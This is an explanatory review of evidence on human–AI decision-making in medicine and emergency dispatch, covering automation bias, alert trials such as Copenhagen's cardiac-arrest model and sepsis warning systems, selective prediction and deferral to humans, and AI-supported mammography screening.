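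Most live trials have not tested whether people notice when the AI is wrong. The Copenhagen trial used real emergency calls, but it tested whether alerts helped dispatchers recognise true cardiac arrests. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a live trial outside emergency care, in which researchers compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. The researchers could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the AI, but this does not show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

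An emergency call centre could record dispatchers' opinions before each alert and count how often a false alert changes a correct opinion. It would have to rely on false alerts that occur anyway, because planting them in real calls would be unethical.

### Which remedies work?

Training does not seem to be enough. Planted errors lowered the Pakistani doctors' scores even after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether they would have done even worse without it. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found that medical students did not reliably distinguish helpful AI influence from harmful influence. They recommend combining courses on AI's limits with practice cases and teacher-led discussion.

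Explanations can help or harm. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 prescribing questions each, with advice from GPT-4o that was correct 73.4% of the time. Adding an explanation raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. The overall effect was a gain of about 3.3 points:

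0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3.

This calculation gives equal weight to correct decisions gained and lost. If a lost decision did more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a gained one did good, the explanations would do more harm than good. The researchers argue that explanations mislead people because a language model writes equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers.

Experienced doctors may be better at judging the reasons an AI gives for its answers. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to identify skin conditions. Among laypeople, explanations from a language model improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

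Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues also had encouraging results with 101 American radiologists, who averaged nearly 14 years of medical experience (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis without a detailed explanation. Part of the gain may have come from better answers by the model, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not.

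Even experts do not always notice when an AI is wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations reduced their accuracy by 9.1 points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

Showing the AI's confidence can also backfire. In Khanna's experiment, some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, explanations reduced accuracy by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 points with the probabilities. The researchers suggest that the percentages left students unsure, and the explanation then persuaded them.

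Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had more success with a separate check on the AI's advice, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three of them. Half the doctors also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a confidence score and colour for each recommendation. Lahore University of Management Sciences registered a plan in which three language models would rate each recommendation. The colour would be red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%.

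Doctors who saw the reminder and colours scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This figure averages the cases with correct and incorrect advice, so it could hide a loss on one of the two. For example, a 20-point gain on cases with incorrect advice and a 5-point loss on the rest would give almost the same average. The trial also cannot separate the effects of the reminder and the colours. The colours might work less well in practice, because language models may make the same natural mistakes as each other and so miss them more often than planted ones.

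Requiring people to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer has had mixed results. In the study by Xu and colleagues, even doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first, particularly when it came with an explanation. Khanna's students all answered first, but explanations of wrong advice still misled them. An agency can also have the system withhold doubtful answers. Researchers have tested this approach with 259 clinicians.

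Any remedy that makes people more sceptical may also make them reject good advice. The doctors in Festor's study caught most of the unsafe recommendations, but said they would also stop 29% of the safe ones.

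## Do people act when the AI is right?

The doctors in Festor's study showed under-reliance when they rejected safe recommendations. Under-reliance means ignoring or discounting correct machine output, and it can cancel the benefit of an accurate model. An alert helps a patient only if it flags a case that staff would have missed or found later, someone acts differently because of it, and the new action improves the patient's health. A study of the model's accuracy tests only whether it flags the right cases.

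### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg and colleagues already had evidence from past calls that their model recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did. Their trial, which ran from September 2018 to December 2019, tested whether dispatchers recognised more arrests when they could see the model's alerts. Each time the model's second-by-second score indicated a possible arrest, a program randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, the dispatcher saw the warning on screen, while in the other, the software suppressed it but recorded when it would have appeared. The same team of dispatchers handled both groups.

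The program assigned 5,242 calls. The researchers then excluded false alerts and other cases, such as repeat calls and arrests in which someone had begun CPR before the call. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time of the model's alert | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
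| Average time of the dispatcher's recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For recognition, the P value was 0.15, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time by chance if the alerts had no effect. A rough calculation from the counts suggests the true effect was between a loss of 1.6 percentage points and a gain of 6.8, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point gain, but dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points.

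In one passage, the paper swaps the two counts of recognised arrests, giving 304 for the group with alerts and 296 for the group without. Those counts would mean recognition rates of 95.6% with alerts and 88.1% without, a clear success for the alerts. The paper's main results and table support the figures given here.

The server failures that left a quarter of calls unprocessed do not bias the comparison, because the program assigned a call only after the model had raised an alert. But they would matter in routine use. A model that processes three-quarters of calls and catches 85% of the arrests in them catches about 64% of all arrests, fewer than the dispatchers' 77.5%.

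### Why did the alerts change so little?

One explanation is that dispatchers had usually recognised the arrest anyway. They missed 32 of the 336 arrests with a suppressed alert. At that rate they would have missed about 30 of the 318 with a visible alert, but they missed 22. On this estimate, the alerts helped dispatchers recognise at most about eight more arrests, and possibly none.

This accounts for the small gain in recognition, but not for the lack of a gain in speed. On average, the model recognised an arrest about 20 seconds before the dispatchers did. Dispatchers who could see the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, and the others 22 seconds after it would have appeared. If dispatchers had acted on the alerts, the 20-second delay should have been much shorter.

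Dispatchers may have held back because most alerts were false. Only 17.8% were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. An alert would be even less likely to be correct on a call where the dispatcher had heard good evidence that the patient was breathing. An alert multiplied the odds of a cardiac arrest by about 33 (the sensitivity of 0.85 divided by the false alarm rate of 0.026), so if the dispatcher had put the chance of an arrest at 1 in 1,000, an alert would raise it to only about 3%. The true rise would probably be smaller, because the calculation treats the model's evidence and the dispatcher's as independent when both come from the same words. A dispatcher can therefore reasonably doubt an alert that later proves right, although even a 3% chance of an arrest justifies asking about breathing again.

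Staff can also start to ignore all alerts when many are false or unhelpful, which is known as alert fatigue. The whole Copenhagen centre received about five alerts a day, so the number is unlikely to have exhausted anyone. But dispatchers could have learned within weeks that most alerts were false.

The warning also came without an explanation, so a dispatcher could not tell whether a description of gasping or something irrelevant had triggered it. The protocol gave dispatchers no option between ignoring the warning and immediately sending two vehicles. A warning that is right about one time in five might work better with a smaller response, such as repeating the question about breathing.

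Blomberg and colleagues thought in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more. The trial cannot show which explanation is right, because all the visible alerts had the same format, threshold and protocol. A centre could find out by randomly varying one feature at a time, for example by showing the caller's key phrase with half of the alerts. Randomising whole shifts or teams would be better than randomising single calls, because dispatchers who learn from visible alerts may become better at recognising cardiac arrests without them. That would hide part of the benefit in a trial like Copenhagen's.

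### Sepsis alerts that staff answered

Hospital staff have responded much more often to alerts from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) than to those from most systems. TREWS is a sepsis model developed at Johns Hopkins University that prompts clinicians to record a judgement on each alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reported that it raised 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. For most systems, the response rate is between 6% and 45%. Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

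The 38% records clinicians' opinions, not how often the alerts were right. Too much or too little trust in TREWS would skew it. Clinicians evaluated 53% of alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours, which is slow by the standards of a dispatch centre.

Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals to find out why they used the system. Few understood how the model worked, and they did not think an explanation of its logic in a particular case would change their decisions. They cared more about being able to check an alert at the bedside. At their request, TREWS raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, which gave them less early warning but let them verify the alert. They contrasted TREWS with the hospital's previous alert, which applied fixed rules and repeatedly prompted one doctor to reorder a blood test for patients who did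 not have sepsis.

If dispatchers think the same way, the lack of a reason in the Copenhagen alert may have mattered less than the difficulty of checking the alert by telephone. But twenty interviews at one hospital are weak evidence for that, and TREWS differed from the Copenhagen system in many other ways. The TREWS developers also adjusted their system in response to staff feedback, so the recorded judgement may not be what made people respond.

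Staff may also act on alerts that are mostly false if the alerts are rare and responding takes little effort. COMPOSER, a sepsis model used in two American emergency departments, had a positive predictive value of about 20%, close to that of the Copenhagen model. Its alerts went to nurses, who each received fewer than two a month. The nurses passed about 55% of them on to doctors, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. Telling a doctor about a patient takes far less effort than sending two emergency vehicles.

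### Did quick confirmation save lives?

The best-known result for TREWS comes from an analysis of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the patients, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this study alongside eight others of AI in live use.

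*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* presents this as a trial that showed reduced mortality, but nobody chose at random which alerts clinicians would confirm quickly. Clinicians may have been quicker with patients who were easier to diagnose and treat, or on days when the ward had enough staff. Those patients might have done better even without an alert. This problem, called confounding, could account for the whole effect.

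In an invented example, 500 patients have clear symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and 500 have unclear symptoms and an 18% risk. Clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the alerts for clear cases and 40% of those for unclear cases. Quick confirmation does not change any patient's risk of death.

| | Clear symptoms | Unclear symptoms | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 400 | 200 | 40 + 36 = 76 | 12.7% |
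| Not confirmed within three hours | 100 | 300 | 10 + 54 = 64 | 16.0% |

Quick confirmation appears to lower mortality by 3.3 points, as in the TREWS study. Statistical adjustment would remove this false effect only if the hospital had recorded how clear each patient's symptoms were. Confounding can also make quick confirmation look less useful than it is, if clinicians hurry to the sickest patients. Taj and colleagues rated the study at serious risk of bias because of confounding.

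COMPOSER's effect on deaths is uncertain for a different reason. After the two emergency departments introduced it, mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than a statistical model predicted from earlier trends, but other changes in care over the same period could have contributed. Patients received antibiotics sooner only when the nurse answered the alert by saying they would notify the doctor immediately, which supports a real effect. But nurses may have been quickest to escalate the most obvious cases, which is the same problem as with TREWS.

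### Randomised trials of hospital alerts

A Thai trial randomly assigned shifts in an emergency department to a machine learning sepsis alert or a conventional rule-based one. In the machine learning group, 68.4% of 256 sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% of 318 in the other group. The trial tested whether a better model improved on an existing alert. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) describes the comparison as standard care, which could give the impression that the other group had no alert. The typical patient in the machine learning group got antibiotics only four minutes sooner (46 minutes against 50), which may be too little to affect survival.

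An American trial with 598 emergency patients found a larger difference. When the model flagged possible sepsis, doctors saw an alert in the patient's record and a pharmacist received an automatic message. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Over the next 28 days, patients spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. Taj and colleagues judged this trial at low risk of bias. The message to the pharmacist may have helped by giving a second person the chance to act, but the trial tested it only together with the alert.

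SCREEN, the largest randomised trial of a sepsis alert described here, covered 60,055 patients at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Its alert used no machine learning and triggered when a patient had at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which the alerts first ran silently on every ward and the wards then switched to visible alerts in random order, a few at a time.

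Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* explains why the result is hard to interpret. In-hospital deaths within 90 days were almost equal, at 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. After adjustment for the ward and the time period, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The adjustment may well be right, because wards with visible alerts contributed more data from later in the COVID-19 pandemic, and 11.8% of their patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the other patients. Having sicker patients in the alert group could have hidden a real benefit. But the estimated benefit depends entirely on how well the statistical model separated the alerts' effect from the pandemic's.

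The alert did change care. Among patients who triggered it, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when they could not. Nurses acknowledged the alert for 73% of patients on wards where it was visible, a far larger share than the increase in fluid treatment, so a hospital that tracks only acknowledgements would overestimate how much its alert affects care. The extra treatment may also have done some harm. After adjustment, patients on these wards had 30% higher odds of a new *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, and 20% higher odds of starting kidney replacement therapy such as dialysis.

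Changing doctors' decisions may or may not help patients, as two Taiwanese trials of AI that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) show. In one trial of 15,965 patients, the AI warned doctors about those at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died when doctors received the warnings, compared with 4.3% when they did not. In the other trial, alerts about weak heart function led doctors to consult heart specialists more often and raised new diagnoses from 1.1% to 1.5% of patients, but did not significantly change deaths within 30 days. Thirty days may be too short for a new diagnosis to affect survival.

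Pooled analyses of sepsis alerts show more favourable results. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* found a 29% lower risk, but only 6 of its 36 studies were randomised. Combining many studies reduces the role of chance but does not remove confounding if most of the studies share it.

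### Dispatch research since Copenhagen

In their 2026 review of AI in dispatch, Lee and colleagues found only one randomised trial besides Copenhagen's. Spangler and colleagues tested a model that assessed the risk of lower-priority patients when too few ambulances were free. Dispatchers prioritised patients correctly in 68.3% of cases with the model and 62.5% without it. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the reviewers rated the trial at high risk of bias. If the gain is real, it may be because the dispatchers still had to choose between patients when they used the model, whereas to act on the Copenhagen alert, dispatchers often had to reconsider a judgement they had already formed.

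Other recent work has focused on accuracy. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested a Norwegian model that combines the call transcript with the patient's medical history and prescriptions. On 2,980 past calls, the model had a sensitivity of 80.6%, a specificity of 79.6% and a positive predictive value of 54.1%. It also flagged 9 of 14 strokes that operators in Bergen had missed.

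In live use, the share of alerts that are correct would be far below 54.1%, because the researchers deliberately included many strokes, which made up 23% of the sample. The Bergen centre takes about 56,000 medical emergency calls a year, and each year it was the first to assess about 416 of the stroke patients in the study's data, or roughly 0.7% of calls. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would raise about 335 true alerts and 11,300 false ones a year, so only about 3% would be correct. The researchers had not yet tuned the alert threshold.

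It is also unclear how much the model would add to what operators already do. Iversen and colleagues did not compare the model with the operators, partly because an operator's suspicion is hard to measure. In their earlier work, operators appeared to recognise 63.4% of strokes when the researchers counted only the official code for the call, and 76.8% when a revised method looked beyond the code. A study that used only the codes would make the operators look worse and the AI more useful.

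UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* reports a comparison of dispatchers with ChatCPR, a system that coaches callers through CPR, on 12 recorded 911 calls. ChatCPR covered 100% of the basic steps and 99% of the more advanced ones, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions. The dispatchers covered 85% and 63%. Because ChatCPR was tested on recordings, no caller acted on its instructions, and the comparison doesn't measure whether a frightened person would have given better compressions. Dispatchers had given CPR instructions in all 12 calls, so the test also doesn't cover emergencies in which callers receive none.

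Many patients can go without CPR instructions even though the dispatcher has recognised the arrest. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers recognised 600 of the 654 arrests but gave CPR instructions in only 414. The 25 callers who could not reach the patient explain little of that gap. An alert about recognition does not help these patients, who far outnumbered those who went without instructions because the dispatcher missed the arrest.

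AI help with what to say can make other parts of a call worse. In *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation* (Fotland, Berge and colleagues, 2026), 22 Norwegian nurses used an AI tool that suggested questions during simulated medical calls. The medical quality of the calls rose from 6.83 to 7.16 on a 10-point scale, but the nurses were no more accurate in judging urgency. They became worse at collecting the patient's location and at making sure the caller understood the plan. The conditions favoured the tool, since the developers had trained it on the same 15 cases used in the test, and the nurses had already handled those cases five months earlier.

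None of these dispatch studies shows that AI helped more patients survive. The Copenhagen paper reports that 31.8% of patients' hearts started beating again with the alert shown and 28.9% with it suppressed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A trial large enough to measure survival would be difficult to run. If recognising a missed arrest raised the patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points (an invented figure), and dispatchers had heeded every alert, recognising 54 extra arrests, about five more of the 654 patients would have survived, a gain of 0.8 points. About 9% of Americans who have a cardiac arrest outside hospital survive. To reliably detect such a small improvement on that rate, researchers would need about 40,000 confirmed arrests, some 60 times as many as in Copenhagen. A trial in one city could more realistically measure the time until the caller's first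 chest compression.

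## Can the system choose which cases a person reviews?

The Copenhagen model either issued an alert or gave no output, so on calls without an alert, dispatchers could not tell a doubtful case from a clear one. With selective prediction, also called deferral, the system would withhold its answer on doubtful cases and leave them to a person. Staff would then see less advice that is likely to be wrong, and might trust the remaining advice more. The benefit depends on how the system selects the cases and how people respond when they receive one.

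### When should the system answer?

The classic rule dates from 1970, when Chow worked out the best trade-off between errors and handovers. The agency first sets the costs. A correct answer usually costs 0 and a wrong one 1, and the cost of a handover, *c*, lies between them, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021). The system then handles each case in four steps:

1. The model estimates the probability of each possible answer.
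2. The software picks the most probable answer and subtracts its probability from 1, which gives the expected error.
3. It compares the expected error with *c*.
4. If the expected error is below *c*, the system gives the answer. Otherwise it hands the case to a person.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with *c* = 0.2. On a yes-or-no question, the system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80% and "no" when it is below 20%. Otherwise, it hands the case to a person. If *c* were above 0.5, the system would never hand over a case, because the more probable of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

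In an emergency, a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose that a missed cardiac arrest has a harm score of 100, a false alarm 1 and a handover to a person 0.5, and that *p* is the probability of an arrest. Answering "no arrest" has an expected harm of 100*p*, which is below 0.5 only if *p* is under 0.5%. Answering "arrest" has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, which is below 0.5 only if *p* is over 50%. The system should therefore hand over every call with *p* between 0.5% and 50%. About 0.7% of Copenhagen's calls are arrests, so a model that used only this base rate would hand over every call.

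### When would a person do better?

Chow's rule gives every handover the same cost, whether or not the person is likely to get the case right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced that fixed cost with the person's own expected error, to which an agency can add the cost of the person's time. Under this approach, known as learning to defer, the system hands over a case when

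model's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of the person's time.

"Loss" means the harm from errors, measured in the same units as the cost of time. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) uses the same condition: asking an expert is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the expert's fee.

Most services can review only a limited number of cases. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that the best policy under such a limit is to rank cases by how far the model's expected loss exceeds the person's. The system sends cases to a person from the top of the list until it reaches the limit, and never sends one on which the person is expected to do worse than the model.

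In an invented example, a centre has 400 calls and its dispatchers can review 100 of them. The model's uncertainty estimates match its error rate for each type of call.

| Type of call (100 of each) | Model's errors | Dispatchers' errors | Errors prevented by review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor audio | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Local dialect | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Caller not with the patient | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Clear description | 2 | 6 | −4 |

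Without any review, the model makes 77 errors. The model's confidence is lowest on the calls with poor audio, but sending those to dispatchers reduces the total only to 75, because the dispatchers can't hear the caller. Sending the dialect calls instead reduces it to 57. Reviewing all 400 calls would take four times as much work as reviewing the dialect calls and still leave 57 errors, because dispatchers would add errors to the clear calls. If 100 reviews had to prevent more than 5 errors to be worthwhile, only the dialect calls would be worth reviewing, even if the dispatchers had time for the rest.

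In practice, no one knows in advance whether the person or the model will be right about a case. Okati and colleagues therefore train a second model on past cases to estimate which new ones a person should take. This requires records of cases that a person and the model judged separately and for which the truth later became known. A centre could collect these by having dispatchers record their opinion before any alert appears.

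Who handles which cases also affects how engineers should train the main model. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, an expert judges one of two patient groups perfectly, and the model is too simple to fit both. If the model is trained on all the patients, it does badly on both groups. It does much better on the second group if it is trained only on those patients and the expert handles the first group.

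Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, estimated the gain from dividing cases between doctors and an algorithm when checking photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of cases and the algorithm on 4%. The best division lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, which freed several doctors to examine each of the harder ones. Ranking images by the estimated difference between the algorithm's error and the doctors' error worked better than ranking them by the algorithm's uncertainty, though that also gave some improvement.

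An emergency service might not be able to assign several people to one difficult call. The calculation also used grades that doctors had already given independently, so it assumes that they would judge an image the same way if they knew the algorithm had referred it to them.

### Confident errors

Chow's rule works well only if the model's probabilities match real frequencies. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. Small errors often do no harm. For example, with *c* = 0.2, the system answers "yes" whether the probability is 88% or 96%. An error does harm when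 it puts a case on the wrong side of the 20% or 80% threshold.

Suppose that *c* = 0.2 and the model gives each of 1,000 cases a 10% probability of being true. The system answers "no" to all of them, because the model's probabilities imply 100 errors, while handing over the cases would count as 200. If 300 of the cases are true, the system makes 300 errors, and handing over the cases would have been better. Staff never review these cases, so they may not discover the errors.

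A well-calibrated model can still make confident errors. If it gives 1,000 calls a 2% probability of cardiac arrest, about 20 of them are arrests. A system that sends a dispatcher only the calls above 5% sends none of those 20.

A model can also be well calibrated on average but wrong about a particular group. Suppose 100 of those 1,000 callers speak a dialect that was rare in the training data, and 11 of the 20 arrests are among them. The true rate is 11% for these callers and 1% for everyone else. The system should send all 100 of these calls to a dispatcher, but it sends none. Models can be just as confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data, which is one reason to check the data before the model runs.

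The model-development studies in Lee's review did not assess calibration, so a dispatch centre would have to check it on its own past calls. The centre could group the calls by score and compare each group's average score with the share of calls that were arrests, separately for each language or district. It could also have a person review a random sample of high-confidence cases.

### What happens when the AI withholds its answer?

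Researchers usually test selective prediction by simulation. They collect separate answers from people and a model on past cases, then assume that people would give the same answers when the model hands them a case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states.

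The clinicians chose treatments for written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, a condition that causes severe shortness of breath. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), any combination of these, or none. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for the lung disease, so the clinicians made three decisions in every case.

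Each clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six more with a model that scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. In three of these six cases, the model was wrong about at least one condition. A randomly chosen group of 125 clinicians saw every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores, but still saw the other scores.

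The results below cover only the conditions whose scores the system would withhold. Missed treatments are reported as a share of the treatments patients needed, and unnecessary treatments as a share of those they did not need.

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

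Wrong scores made clinicians less accurate, as research on automation bias would predict. Withholding the scores brought unnecessary treatments back to about the level without AI, but it did not reduce missed treatments. With the scores withheld, clinicians missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they had without AI, a statistically significant increase. The 7-point difference in accuracy between these two conditions was not statistically significant, and the researchers did not directly test the 5-point gain in accuracy from withholding the wrong scores instead of showing them. Missed treatments may also be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

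Before they could continue, clinicians who would see the message had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians still took the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The visible scores may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure may treat the pneumonia without checking for heart failure.

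Clearer wording might prevent the misunderstanding but would do less to reduce the distraction. To reduce that, the system could have the reviewer judge the withheld condition before it shows the other scores. In an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, Bondi and colleagues showed people either all of the AI's output or none of it, and found that deferral could reduce the harm from wrong predictions. This fits the idea that showing only some of the scores causes part of the problem.

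Experience with decision-support tools may help too. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one in their practice, and by only 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

Every clinician treated the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the change. But tired clinicians would probably have made more errors of both kinds, and unnecessary treatments barely rose.

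The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong score and a few correct ones, so that about 11% of the withheld scores were correct. A hospital does not know the diagnoses in advance, so its system would show some wrong scores and probably withhold more correct ones, and the benefit would likely be smaller. The results also leave out the scores that the model always showed, which were mostly correct, so they do not indicate whether the system as a whole helped.

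A dispatch screen could cause the same problem if it usually shows a cardiac arrest score but sometimes leaves it blank. If the screen instead prompted the dispatcher to ask again about the patient's breathing, the dispatcher would have something to do and would be less likely to mistake the missing score for reassurance.

### Sending part of a case to a person

A system can also ask a person about only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, propose a method for decisions that depend on several separate judgements, or factors. The AI rates every factor, a person judges only a few, and a statistical model combines all the ratings to predict the outcome. In its simplest form, the method ranks factors by

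value of asking = (effect on the outcome)² × (variation in human judgements that the AI's ratings do not explain).

For example, an AI might always rate a document's clarity two points too high. The statistical model can correct for that, so a person's clarity rating adds nothing. If the AI instead gives every document nearly the same originality rating, while people's ratings vary widely, a person's rating adds a lot, provided that originality affects the outcome.

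Tan and colleagues tested the method on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a conference on AI research. They divided peer review into ten aspects and predicted the average score that reviewers gave each paper on a 10-point scale. With ratings from GPT-5-mini alone, the average error was about 0.70 points. With human judgements on all ten aspects, it was 0.481. With the AI's ratings plus human judgements on the three best aspects, it was 0.475. When two other language models supplied the AI ratings, the error with three human-judged aspects was within 0.013 points of the error with the full human review.

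The researchers also tried choosing the aspects on which they expected the AI and the reviewers to disagree most. With two aspects, the predictions were 0.08 to 0.14 points worse than with the proposed method. Having a person review a large disagreement is not worthwhile if the disagreement is predictable or has little effect on the outcome.

When allowed three aspects, the method chose the strength of the evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so a fixed checklist would have worked equally well. That could help an emergency service, since staff can learn a checklist in advance.

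For this test, a language model extracted the human judgements from existing reviews, so no reviewer answered any questions. The same reviews also supplied the scores to be predicted, which made the task easier. When the judgements came from one reviewer and the scores from others, three aspects still provided 88.7% to 94.5% of the improvement available from all ten, compared with 93.5% to 97.8% in the main test.

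The method also misses factors that rarely come up. It never chose ethics, which appeared in at most 3.8% of reviews. In dispatch, a gas leak or a weapon at the scene affects few calls but can kill the crew. Tan and colleagues recommend that a person always judge such factors, regardless of the ranking.

The study does not claim that the method saves time, because a reviewer still has to read the whole paper before judging any part of it. Dispatchers already listen to the whole call, so an extra question might take them only a few seconds.

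### Risk scores in breast cancer screening

A large Swedish trial called MASAI tested a related idea, using AI risk scores to decide whether one or two radiologists should read a mammogram. In Sweden, two normally read each one. In the AI group, software scored every examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported on the first 80,033 women. About 7% of examinations in the AI group scored 10, and these contained 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found. Radiologists found one cancer per 14 examinations that scored 10, but only one per about 5,000 that scored 1 to 7. A second reading of the low-scoring examinations would therefore have taken a lot of work and found few extra cancers.

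The full trial included 105,934 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the number of cancers found and the number of readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

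| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI group narrowly met that standard. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the lower number of interval cancers (82 against 93) as a benefit, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

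The higher sensitivity came mainly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group, although the women in the two groups were similar and should have had about the same number. Some of the difference may be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared after the trial ended, and others might never have caused harm.

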